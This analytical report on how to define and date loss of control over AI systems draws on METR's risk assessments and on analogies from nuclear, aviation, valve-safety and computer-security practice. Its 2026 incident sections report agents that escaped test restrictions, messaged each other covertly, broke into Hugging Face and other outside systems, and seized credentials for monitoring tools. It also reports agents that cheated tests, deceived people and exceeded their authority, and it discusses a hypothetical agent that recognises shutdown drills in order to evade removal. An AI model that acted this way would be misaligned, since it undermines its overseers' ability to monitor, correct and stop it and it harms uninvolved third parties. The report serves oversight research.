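METR took roughly this approach in its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers 16 February to 16 March 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI agents. METR then assessed whether agents inside the companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start a rogue deployment.

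"Means" covers what the agents could do. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises the findings, describes agents that completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

To assess agents' motives, METR gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of bad behaviour and relied more on a catalogue of real incidents and on cheating in its own tests. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority in order to finish or appear to have finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

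A model's opportunity to misbehave undetected depends on safeguards. The companies' monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied and it could be defeated. A METR researcher who spent some weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving model got past the existing monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's private notes and brainstorming. The most advanced models did that kind of thinking in readable text, so METR concluded that they would find it very hard to defeat the monitors.

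METR concluded from the combined evidence that agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust. It judged that the agents could not have hidden a sizeable deployment from an active investigation or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

In this report's terms, METR put a bound on irrecoverable loss but not on unnoticed loss. If M is everything a large AI company can do once it is determined to shut a system down, R(t) was high in March 2026, even for a system that would have recognised every drill. But a company actively investigates only when it suspects something, so the finding is compatible with a small hidden deployment that nobody was looking for, much like the invoice agent's second process.

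A model that knows it is being measured could deliberately underperform, which would make a capability bound too low. This is harder to keep up than good behaviour in a drill. METR drew on the companies' daily use of these agents for real engineering as well as on tests, so a model would have to hold back in its daily work too. The bound also goes out of date quickly. METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months, and part of its case was that reasoning was readable, which is less true of Astra.

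METR calls the exercise a pilot and acknowledges its limits. Any company could have withdrawn without public notice before it approved the use of its private information, so readers would not know if a fifth company had done so. Participants could remove or anonymise non-public details, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the removals highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither easy to defend nor central to the assessment, partly because its work depends on good relations with the companies. But the companies had no right to approve the public report, and METR stands by its conclusions.

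METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but the reviews it published that autumn were narrower and covered only Anthropic. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal version of its report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it made no redactions. METR had far more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November. It agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed low catastrophic risks, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. That review is about how much AI speeds up AI research, so it doesn't update the earlier bound on rogue deployments.

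### Graded judgements

When developers can no longer rely on a limit to a model's abilities, they rely on judgements of likelihood. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is the most explicit example. Its section on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend) consists of numbered claims with grades of likelihood. One claim is that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is "very unlikely" in the models the report covers. Anthropic supports this with four narrower claims, based on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with adversarial training, how it trained these models, and its tests of them. Two of the four have the grade "unlikely" and two have "somewhat unlikely".

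Several modest pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion if they are independent. Suppose each of the four cuts the odds of hidden misalignment to a third. If the probability starts at 5%, all four together lower it to about 0.07%. But if they all depend on one assumption, such as that models don't recognise tests, the four may lower it little further than one would alone, to about 1.7%. They seem likely to be partly dependent. For example, experience with earlier models is reassuring only if those models weren't hiding anything either, and Anthropic's evidence for that includes tests those models might have recognised.

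The "very unlikely" claim also fits the research agent poorly, because the agent's misalignment isn't pervasive. It behaves well except when it faces removal, which is closer to what Anthropic calls context-dependent misalignment. For severe, unknown misalignment of this kind, Anthropic instead claims that the *expected harm* is low. A developer can defend this claim even if such faults are fairly common, as long as they do little damage or safeguards limit it. Anthropic acknowledges that such faults may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects, and that awareness of tests may be more widespread than it believes.

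These grades change in response to evidence. In April 2026 Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models", and disclosed errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. The August report raised the rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low", according to the Japanese technology site ITmedia. Even a search for past events can miss some of them. Anthropic's first scan for security incidents overlooked a set of transcripts that contained one, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

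Academic reviewers are more cautious than the developers. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to loss of control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and self-replication. Three reviewers independently rated each study on whether it measured the right property, whether it covered all of that property, and whether its result would hold outside the laboratory, and they settled disagreements by majority vote. They rated six of the eight properties "weakly plausible" and gave loss of control overall the same rating. They rated self-replication "speculative" because the two studies of it disagreed. No study got the top rating for whether its result would hold outside the laboratory.

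The exception was situational awareness, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, which they judged "weakly implausible". This seems to conflict with the evidence that models recognise tests, partly because the review covers models only up to mid-2025, but more because of how it defines situational awareness. Uuk and colleagues discount studies in which a model might simply have remembered a published test from its training data, because such memory doesn't show self-knowledge. This distinction doesn't matter in a shutdown drill, because an evasive agent that recognises the drill will comply, whether it relies on memory or deep self-knowledge. The verdict also changes to "weakly plausible" under more generous scoring.

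The 5% used in the drill calculation has no empirical source, and the result depends on it. It can't be derived from "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence and isn't a probability. Someone who starts from 20% ends at 1.2% after 300 clean drills at 99% recognition, about five times the figure for someone who starts from 5%.

Uuk and colleagues suspect that better research can improve the evidence only up to a point. Researchers could learn for certain whether a dangerous system would escape a real shutdown only by giving it a real chance to escape, which no responsible laboratory would do. Uuk and colleagues also call monitoring after deployment necessary but insufficient, because operators may be unable to detect the most severe incidents, trace them to a cause or recover from them.

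### What an operator can claim

The capacity-based definition is usable, but it is easier to apply to some systems than to others. The invoice company can measure R(t) almost directly, because its agent's fault doesn't depend on who is watching. A large developer may be able to show, as METR did for four of them in March 2026, that no system it runs could withstand a determined attempt at shutdown. This claim is about what the systems are able to do, so it becomes outdated as models improve.

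The engineers can only estimate how likely it is that the research agent is still under control. A useful estimate would state the probability they started from, how varied the drills were, how often the agent might have recognised them, and how much of its reasoning people could read. Reporting only 300 successes would suggest a failure rate below 1%, which the evidence may not support.

If a system were capable enough to survive a real shutdown, recognised every drill and left no trace of that recognition in its reasoning, the engineers could not show whether they were able to stop it. They would have to report their ability to stop it as unknown. If a regulator let them answer only "in control" or "not in control", they would have to guess.

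## How other safety fields treat failures nobody has noticed

Regulators in older industries rarely make operators guess like this, because they ask separately what state the equipment was in and when somebody found out. The three definitions of loss of control may also serve different purposes rather than compete. A capacity-based definition could describe the system, while observation could determine when the operator has to file a report.

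Functional safety, nuclear power, aviation and computer security all have long experience of hidden failures. The phrase "loss of control" doesn't help much in comparing them, because its meaning varies. Stix and colleagues found that it covers both a skidding car and unauthorised access to personal data. They also found that in nuclear documents it can mean either a runaway chain reaction or a missing radioactive source.

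### The valve that failed in March

Refineries and chemical plants have shut-off valves that stay open for years and then have to close within seconds. Under IEC 61508, the international standard for the electronic systems that operate such equipment, a failure is dangerous if it would stop the safety function from working when needed, and undetected if the automatic diagnostics don't reveal it. A valve that jammed open in March, and that nobody has needed to close since, has a "dangerous undetected" failure. Using this category means accepting that a failure can begin before anyone notices it.

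Plants look for these failures with proof tests, in which engineers operate the valve and check that it closes. If dangerous undetected failures occur at a rate of λ per year and the tests are T years apart, then

average unavailability ≈ λT/2.

Suppose λ is 0.02 per year, or one failure every fifty years on average, and the plant tests the valve once a year. A failure is about equally likely on any day between two tests, so on average it lasts six months before a test reveals it. The valve is therefore unavailable about 1% of the time (0.02 × 0.5). With monthly tests, a failure lasts half a month on average, and the valve is unavailable about 0.08% of the time.

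| How the plant finds the failure | Average time it lasts | Share of the time the valve wouldn't close |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly test | 6 months | 1% |
| Monthly test | Half a month | 0.08% |
| Immediate alarm, then an 8-hour repair | 8 hours | 0.002% |

The valve fails equally often in all three rows. Detecting a failure sooner shortens it but doesn't change whether it happened. The last column is also the probability that the valve would fail if needed at a random moment, which is 1 − R(t) averaged over the year. Safety engineers have therefore spent decades calculating something very similar to loss of control under the capacity-based definition, but for valves rather than AI agents.

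The formula assumes that the test finds every dangerous failure. Guidance in the sixth part of IEC 61508 allows for tests that don't. If a test can reveal only a share c of the dangerous failures, and the rest stay hidden until an overhaul every L years, then

average unavailability ≈ cλT/2 + (1 − c)λL/2.

With c at 90% and an overhaul every ten years, the valve is unavailable 1.9% of the time under yearly tests and 1.1% under monthly ones. Testing twelve times as often helps much less than before, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from failures the test can't find. The invoice company's Friday evening shutdown was also a test that missed some failures. The engineer looked only at the control panel, so he could have repeated the test every week without finding the second process.

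### The pump that nobody called on

US regulations apply similar reasoning to what nuclear power plants must report. Under the current text of *§ 50.73 Licensee event report system* (eCFR), a rule dating from 1983, plants must report, among other things, any condition that "could have prevented the fulfillment of the safety function" of systems needed to shut down the reactor, remove its heat, contain radioactive material or limit the consequences of an accident.

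NUREG-1022 (2013), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's guidance on the reporting rule, explains the words "could have." In one of its examples, a standby pump seizes during a test, and engineers find that it contains the wrong lubricant. They open the backup pump and find the same lubricant. The backup pump has not failed, because it has not been needed. But it is reasonable to assume that it would have failed, so the plant has to report the condition.

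This kind of claim seemed hard to prove against a company that insists it could have stopped its agent. The NRC can establish it because it requires only a "reasonable expectation" that the safety function would have failed, and accepts physical evidence such as the lubricant. It also considers several similar failures enough to doubt the whole system, even before anyone knows the cause. In a case it described in 1985, one control rod stuck during a test at a working reactor. Further tests found three more rods that would not go in and eleven that hesitated. The plant's operators treated the failures as unrelated, so they reported none of them, but oil in the air supply was making the valves fail.

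The rule also limits which backups a plant can count. A single broken part isn't normally reportable if a spare in the same system would have worked in its place. But if the whole system would have failed, the plant must report it, even if a different safety system could have taken over. By the same logic, the invoice company couldn't excuse its useless shutdown procedure by saying it could still cut the power to the server room.

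Some failures of knowledge are reportable too. During maintenance at one plant, a switch in the wrong position disabled both sets of detectors that monitor the reactor at very low power. The NRC classes this as a condition that could have prevented shutdown, though nothing was wrong with the shutdown equipment. Plants must also telephone the NRC if they lose a significant part of the instruments in the control room. The guidance treats the person at the controls as a "component" of the system, so a failure to act can be reportable, just as a broken pump can be. These provisions give some support to the knowledge-based definition, but they cover only the instruments and actions that a safety function depends on, and they don't require the staff to know everything that would change their decisions.

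### The date of a failure found in a test

If a test finds a broken pump, the pump presumably broke before the test. For reporting purposes, though, the NRC tells plants to assume that it broke when the fault was discovered, unless firm evidence shows that it broke earlier. It does this for an administrative reason, although the assumption resembles the observation-based definition. Each plant's licence limits how long equipment can be out of service, and a plant normally has to report a failure under this part of the rule only if it lasted longer than that limit. If every failed test counted as weeks of failure, the NRC would receive many reports of routine faults that the tests had caught as intended.

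In the guidance's example, a plant may run for seven days with a component out of service, and then has eight hours to shut down. A monthly test finds that the component doesn't work, and maintenance records show that somebody assembled it wrongly 30 days earlier. The plant must report the fault because the component had not worked since then. Without those records, the plant could have treated the fault as new, repaired it within the week and reported nothing.

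A functional safety engineer with the same pump and no records would assume that it had been broken for about half the time since the last test. Under the reporting presumption, that time is zero. Both conventions are reasonable, because the engineer needs an estimate of risk that is right on average, while the NRC needs a rule for deciding which of thousands of small faults should be reported.

When a test is late, the NRC instead tells plants to assume that the failure dates from when the test was due, again unless there is firm evidence of another date. A plant that delays a test therefore makes its record worse if the equipment turns out to be broken. This partly solves the problem that the observation-based definition rewards operators who don't look. Suppose the invoice company had been required to run a drill on 1 April but didn't run it until November. Under the nuclear convention,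 its loss of control would date from 1 April at the latest, even if nobody could reconstruct what the agent had done in the spring.

Plants have 60 days from discovery to file a written report. Discovery generally means the day a technician sees the problem, not the day an engineer finishes evaluating it, although a condition that nobody had recognised as a fault may need some evaluation before it counts as discovered. If a condition could have disabled a safety system at some time in the three years before the plant found it, but no longer could by then, the plant must still file the written report but doesn't have to make the telephone call. A similar rule would require the invoice company to file a report even if a server update had repaired its agent in May and an engineer had only worked this out from old logs in November.

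The form has room for both the date a condition began and the date the plant discovered it, but the event date can mislead. When nobody knows when a condition began, the NRC tells plants to enter the discovery date as the event date and give their best estimate of the start date in the text. In the NRC's example, a plant finds a design flaw in March 1997 in a component it installed in 1986. The event date is in 1997, and readers learn only from the text that the flaw may be eleven years old. The report must also state how the plant discovered the failure and, for equipment that failed or was already out of action, when it was last shown to work.

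Such reports are fairly common. The NRC's *50.73 Licensee Event Reports that may report Defects and Noncompliance* lists several from 2024, including one about a relief valve that failed to open during a test and one about two chilled-water trains at the South Texas Project whose failure "could have prevented" a safety function. The NRC may soon change some of its rules. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists the reporting of non-emergency events among the requirements that the NRC proposed to update in September.

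### Pilots who don't know they have lost control

Aviation accident investigators, by contrast, classify an accident as "loss of control in flight" based on what the aircraft did. Roughly, it must have departed in an extreme way from the path its crew intended, but the crew don't have to have noticed. A jammed rudder that no pilot has yet tried to use doesn't qualify. It is a system failure, which has a separate entry in the international list of accident categories.

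Aviation investigators count control as lost even if the pilot didn't notice, and they record the pilot's ignorance as part of the explanation for the accident. Flight doctors distinguish several types of spatial disorientation, in which a pilot has a false sense of the aircraft's position or motion, and the first type is unrecognised disorientation. In cloud or darkness, a slow turn can feel like level flight after about 20 seconds, because the fluid in the inner ear has caught up with the motion. A pilot who trusts that feeling may let the turn steepen into a spiral dive.

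The best-known accident involving a crew that misunderstood its situation is probably Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up. It hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected. France's accident investigation bureau, the BEA, concluded in its 2012 final report that the crew never understood they were in a stall and so never tried to recover from one.

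The instruments gave the pilots confusing feedback. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped because the measured airspeed had fallen so low that the computers rejected the data behind the warning. When the pilot later lowered the nose, which was the right response, the data became valid again and the warning came back. A pilot who trusted the warning could have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the stall.

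The capacity-based definition fits this accident poorly. For at least the first part of the stall, firmly lowering the nose would probably have saved the aircraft, and the crew had the controls to do it. By that definition, they still had control while the aircraft was falling, which hardly any pilot would say. The knowledge-based definition fits better, because the crew didn't understand that they needed to correct anything. The observation-based definition fits worst if the observer has to be the operator, since the crew never recognised the failure. Investigators could date the failure to the second only because a search team recovered the flight recorders from the seabed nearly two years later.

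### Intruders and false readings

In computer security, the hidden failure is usually an intruder who is trying to avoid detection. Investigators date an intrusion from when the attacker got in, and call the time until somebody detects it the dwell time. The security company Mandiant reports that the median dwell time in its own investigations fell from 416 days in 2011 to 11 days in 2024. Part of the fall is due to ransomware gangs, who reveal themselves to demand payment. The figures also leave out intrusions that nobody has found.

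European data protection law also separates a breach from the reporting of it. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach as a breach of security that leads to harms such as the loss, alteration or disclosure of personal data. The definition doesn't mention whether anyone knows about the breach. Article 33 gives the organisation 72 hours, where feasible, to notify the regulator after becoming aware of the breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. European regulators interpret awareness as a reasonable degree of certainty that a breach has happened.

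The GDPR's 72-hour deadline for reporting a data breach starts when an organisation becomes aware of the breach, so it doesn't start for an organisation that never looks. But the GDPR also requires appropriate security, and poor monitoring can violate that duty. In 2014 an intruder broke into the reservation systems of the hotel group Starwood. Marriott bought Starwood in 2016 and discovered the breach in 2018. The deadline hadn't started during those four years, but in 2020 the UK's data protection regulator fined Marriott £18.4 million for inadequate security, including insufficient monitoring. The fine covered only the months after the GDPR took effect in May 2018.

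Intruders can also corrupt the evidence that operators rely on. Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers identified in 2010, sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. The engineer Ralph Langner analysed its code in *To Kill a Centrifuge* (2013) and found that one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings, then played them back in a loop while it closed valves and let the pressure in the centrifuges rise. The control room's screens showed normal operation. The plant's control program received the same false readings, so its automatic protections were not triggered either.

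Staff at Natanz replaced broken centrifuges without knowing that they no longer controlled the valves. Dating the loss of control by observation would mean choosing between the day the centrifuges began to break, which staff could see, and the day anyone understood why.

### A shared pattern, with one disagreement

| Field | What counts as the failure | Does something have to happen first? | Role of discovery |
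|---|---|---|---|
| Functional safety | A safety function that wouldn't work on a demand | No | Limits how long the failure lasts |
| US nuclear reporting | A condition that could have prevented a safety function | No | Starts the 60-day clock and often supplies the recorded date |
| Aviation | An aircraft departs from its intended path | Yes | Helps explain the accident |
| Computer security | An intruder gets in | Yes, the entry itself | Ends the dwell time and, for personal data, starts the 72-hour clock |

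All four fields define the failure independently of whether the operator knows about it, and they record discovery separately. The nuclear presumption about timely tests is the only real exception, and firm evidence overrides it. This counts strongly against making observation part of the definition of loss of control.

It supports the capacity-based definition less strongly. Functional safety and nuclear reporting treat the inability to respond as a failure in itself, whereas aviation and computer security require an event, though nobody has to notice it. The invoice agent's case would probably count as a failure under either approach, because setting up a second process under a maintenance account is an event much like an intrusion. If an engineer had instead broken the shutdown procedure by accident while the agent behaved perfectly, the company would be in the same position as the plant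 with the wrong lubricant, and only functional safety and nuclear reporting would class that as a failure.

The definition of lost control therefore doesn't also have to determine when a report is due. An AI incident register could judge whether control was lost by people's capacity to control the system, and set the reporting deadline from when they became aware of the loss. AI reporting laws already set their deadlines in roughly this way. It would also help to include the nuclear form's other entries. For the invoice company, the discovery date would be November and the estimated start March. The entry for when the shutdown procedure was last shown to work would be blank, and a regulator might learn more from that than from either date.

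### Valves that know about the test

Proof tests work because a valve behaves the same way in a test as in a fire. Barrett and colleagues point out that traditional hazard analysis has worked best for systems that don't learn, adapt or develop new capabilities, where most behaviour is deterministic and people can trace failures to broken parts. An AI system may fail to meet many of those conditions.

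If an agent recognises every drill, c is 0 in the formula for imperfect tests, so the term containing T disappears and the average unavailability is λL/2 however often the company tests. If only a real demand would reveal the evasion, L is the whole time until that demand. Even λ is doubtful, because the formula treats the failure rate as steady and model upgrades may change it.

Machines have detected tests before, though only because people built them to. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected laboratory emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during them. In 2015, the U.S. Environmental Protection Agency said that some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. More laboratory tests would not have revealed the problem. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting portable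 instruments in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads. Similarly, an AI agent's real work could be monitored through a channel that the agent can't influence, as an independent pressure gauge might have exposed Stuxnet. Like other monitoring, this can detect an evasion only after it has begun.

Backups are also less reassuring for AI. If a company runs a second copy of the same model to watch the first, the two copies are like two pumps with the same lubricant, because whatever makes one evade its operators may make the other help it or stay silent. Under the NRC's reasoning, they would count as a single safeguard until someone showed otherwise.

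The nearest nuclear parallel to the research agent may be another example in the NRC's guidance, about an emergency generator whose control panel has lacked proper earthquake restraints since the plant was built. The generator would start in every routine test, because none of them includes an earthquake. Based on an engineering evaluation, the NRC still treats it as having been out of service for longer than the licence allows. Engineers can calculate what an earthquake would do to an unrestrained panel, but nobody can yet reliably work out from a model's weights what the model would do if it found a ticket for its permanent removal.

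## AI incidents of 2026 that developers discovered late

In the best-documented incidents of 2026, AI agents went beyond the systems they had permission to use and got into other people's computers. The developers often found out weeks or months later.

In most of these incidents, developers may have been able to stop their agents but not known that they needed to. If so, most of the incidents count as loss of control under a knowledge-based definition but not under a capacity-based one.

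| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When others were told | Could the developer stop the system once it knew? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | Public: 16 July (the intrusion), 21 July (OpenAI's role) | Yes, but that attack was over |
| Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations | From April | Anthropic, in a review of its runs | By 30 July | Public: 30 July | Probably nothing was left to stop |
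| OpenAI and the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme | 18 June | – | August | Australian government: 10 September | – |
| A test of Google's Gemini by the security company Irregular | May | – | By September | Google confirmed it in September | – |
| An agent in an OpenAI training run gets past its internet restrictions | 20 September | Apparently OpenAI | Within five days | Public: by 25 September | Yes, it stopped the run |

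A dash means that the dates alone don't settle the question.

### What people at OpenAI knew

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. The agents that broke into it were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit security flaws. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating. Their *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. About 700 of them joined the attack.

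Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and said it had reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It knew the intruder was an AI agent but not which model the agent ran on, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

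An alert on 19 July about activity inside OpenAI's network led the company to its own agents, which the news from Hugging Face had not done. While investigating the alert, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. On 20 July the two companies compared findings and realised that they were probably investigating the same incident.

Counting from 11 July, detection took nine days, but some people at OpenAI had seen parts of the problem much earlier. OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence. Around 26 May, an internal team saw agents using the internet when they weren't allowed to, and one using an improvised message board. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the on-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had knocked out a shared software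 repository, responders discovered that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't appreciate that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some warnings and failed to act on others. OpenAI accepts in hindsight that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

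The hypothesis is therefore too simple for this case. In June the responders had much of the relevant information but misjudged it, which was a failure of decision. In early July the company had the information, but it hadn't reached the people who most needed it. OpenAI as a whole seems to have been unaware of what was happening only from 8 July, when the agents got back onto the internet.

The knowledge-based definition must specify whose knowledge counts. If any employee's knowledge is enough, OpenAI knew in May that agents were evading their limits, but if it must be the knowledge of someone who could order a stop and understood why one was needed, OpenAI didn't know enough until 19 July. The second reading makes more sense, because nobody can correct a problem through a warning that never reaches a decision-maker.

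### Whether OpenAI could have stopped the agents

The models ran in OpenAI's own test environment, and staff could stop them once they decided to. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping ExploitGym runs at 17:37. By the next day, they had blocked the test from starting.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, during the attack, a large share of the agents, including its most important coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but thinks an outside process probably killed them, which would make this something like an accidental shutdown drill. Activity against Hugging Face dropped significantly, partly because of the stoppage and partly because the agents weren't finding what they were searching for. The remaining agents carried on until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

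This supports the view that OpenAI could have ended the attack by ending the runs, but it is less clear how quickly it could have done so. In the five and a half hours between the alert and the first shutdowns on 19 July, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool. An agent that used those credentials might have made the next alert less likely. OpenAI says it is now building tools that let responders halt tests "quickly and conclusively", which suggests that it didn't have good tools for this in July.

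The pace of the Hugging Face attack gives a rough time limit. The agents took under 13 hours to go from running their first code on one of its servers to having administrator access across several groups of machines. If an alert had come at the start and OpenAI had again needed five and a half hours, it would have begun cutting the agents off less than halfway through that period. That would have been too late to protect the first credentials, which the agents had taken that morning. In the notation used earlier, R(t) was probably high for a time limit of 13 hours and may have been low for a limit of one hour.

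Restricting the agents was much harder than shutting them down. In the rebuild of 5 and 6 July, OpenAI tried to correct the problem by closing the routes that the agents had used. This seemed to work at first, and three early attempts to reach outside addresses failed. Another attempt succeeded just after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt repository came online, and OpenAI didn't notice for 11 days.

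The correction had failed, but the responders had new reason to think it had worked, as in the invoice company's Friday evening shutdown. Under the capacity-based definition, this was an unnoticed loss of control with respect to containment.

Ending the runs wouldn't have removed everything either. On 19 July, agents powered by a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access to the repository. OpenAI also had to find every workload using the family of models behind the attack before it could shut them all down. By 23 July staff had reported that all of these workloads were off, but they later found one more version of the models running and shut it down on 29 July.

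Most of this account of who knew what comes from OpenAI, which has an interest in it. METR didn't check it, because OpenAI's response and the later attack on OpenAI's own systems were outside the agreed scope. For its own findings, METR had about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyse, and it delegated much of that work to AI agents that it describes as often unreliable.

### Six runs in 141,006

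Anthropic's incidents fit the hypothesis better. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology (IST), reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs and found six in which Claude models had reached the open internet and got into the systems of three organisations. The runs took place in an outside testing partner's environment. Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The earliest case dates from April, so detection took between three and four months.

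Runs like these are easy to miss. Someone who read 1,000 of the 141,006 runs, chosen at random, would have had about a 4% chance of finding at least one of the six. To have a 95% chance, they would have needed to read about 55,000. Anthropic's review also missed an incident at first.

Anthropic could presumably have ended any of the runs, but nobody tried because nobody knew anything was wrong. Even an immediate alert might not have prevented the harm. In one run, Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package that stayed online for roughly an hour and ran on 15 computers belonging to people uninvolved in the test. A developer that took as long to respond as OpenAI did on 19 July would have acted more than four hours after the package went offline. So Anthropic kept control if control only requires being able to correct the system within a day, but perhaps not if it requires correcting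 the system in time to protect those 15 computers.

In the Medicare case, OpenAI learned in August of an incident that had happened on 18 June, 44 to 74 days earlier. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days after learning of it. This second delay doesn't count as a loss of control by OpenAI under any of the three definitions, but it meant that officials couldn't look for damage until they were told.

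The discovery date is hardest to establish for the Gemini test. Google confirmed the incident in September but may have known about it long before, so its detection lag could have been anything from days to about four months. Irregular, which ran the agent in the test, may have noticed the incident in May, before Google, the model's developer, learned of it. It is also possible that neither company noticed at the time.

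OpenAI responded faster to an incident on 20 September, when an agent in a training run got past the restrictions on its internet access. OpenAI stopped the run and reported the incident within five days. It had probably been just as able to stop a run in May, but by September it had expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning. It also expected staff who received a serious alert to pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that the alert was a false alarm. These changes may explain the faster response, though they didn't prevent the agent from getting past the restrictions.

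### Three verdicts on each case

| Incident | Capacity-based definition | Observation-based definition | Knowledge-based definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Power to restrict the agents lost by 8 July; power to shut them down kept, given some hours | Lost on 20 July, or in late May if an internal team's sighting counts | Lost until 19 or 20 July |
| Anthropic's evaluations | Kept, unless correction had to work within about an hour | Lost in July, when the review found the failures | Lost from April until the review |
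| Medicare portal | Depends on whether OpenAI could have stopped the system in June | Lost in August | Lost from 18 June until August |
| Gemini test | Depends on what Google or Irregular could have stopped in May | Lost by September, or earlier if Irregular saw the failure | Depends on what each company knew in May |
| 20 September | Power to restrict lost; power to shut down kept | Lost when OpenAI noticed, within five days | Lost for five days at most |

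The Medicare and Gemini rows assume that something happened which the operator would have wanted to correct.

On one reading, the observation-based definition dates OpenAI's loss of control earlier than the other definitions do, because the internal team saw agents break their internet restrictions in May. People normally expect this definition to date a loss late. It is also hard to apply to Hugging Face's discovery. Hugging Face's staff saw an intruder in their systems, and OpenAI's staff had seen a compromised software repository, but until 20 July nobody had connected the two and worked out that OpenAI's agents had escaped a test and broken into another company.

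The hypothesis holds up well for shutdown. In every case with enough detail to judge, the developer could end the runs once it knew about the problem, or the runs seem to have finished already. The hypothesis doesn't hold for containment, where OpenAI tried and failed to restrict its agents. IST found that the summer incidents shared three conditions: some safety classifiers were off, nobody was monitoring in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. The lack of monitoring limited what developers knew, while the route to the internet was a weakness in the controls themselves.

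Anthropic's runs show the difference between the two definitions most clearly. A defender of the capacity-based definition has to say that Anthropic was in control of Claude while Claude was breaking into strangers' systems and nobody at the company knew. I think most people would find that hard to accept, which is a good reason to add some knowledge requirement. The defender can reply that it is clearer to name what was missing, as with the blindfolded lorry driver, than to say that all control was lost.

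These cases provide little evidence about systems that would resist being shut down. The agents in the Hugging Face attack were trying to pass a test, or to appear to have passed it, and had no obvious reason to keep running afterwards. METR found agents that risked failing their own tasks to gather information for other agents, and some crashed or ended their own runs in the process. OpenAI's success in switching off such agents is therefore weak evidence about the research agent.

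### The case that these were configuration errors

Many people would say that the developers in these incidents made mistakes in setting up their tests but never lost control of anything. On this view, the developers left a test connected to the internet, or gave agents an impossible task and faulty containment, and the software did what it was built to do.

Anthropic's account of its own incidents is similar. Anthropic attributed them to a misunderstanding with its testing partners, and Claude's instructions had set no limits on which systems it could access. Fortune (2026) similarly describes the Hugging Face attack as the work of agents that were just completing a task. It quotes a co-author of Hugging Face's technical account, who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

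OpenAI's figures also support the milder reading. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents mostly looked for another way to solve a task when there was no legitimate one. OpenAI had also switched off safeguards that its customers' systems use. In its preliminary experiments, agents were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get.

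But a configuration error can also cause a loss of control. The wrong lubricant in the nuclear plant's pumps, for example, was only a maintenance mistake. Whether control was lost depends on what the operators could do or know afterwards, whoever made the mistake.

Correcting the configuration may have been enough to fix Anthropic's open connection. At OpenAI, agents found another way out less than two days after the repair, through a previously unknown flaw. The models were also part of the cause. OpenAI found that agents had sometimes earned rewards in training for exploiting their surroundings, and that they did this more often as one of the training runs went on.

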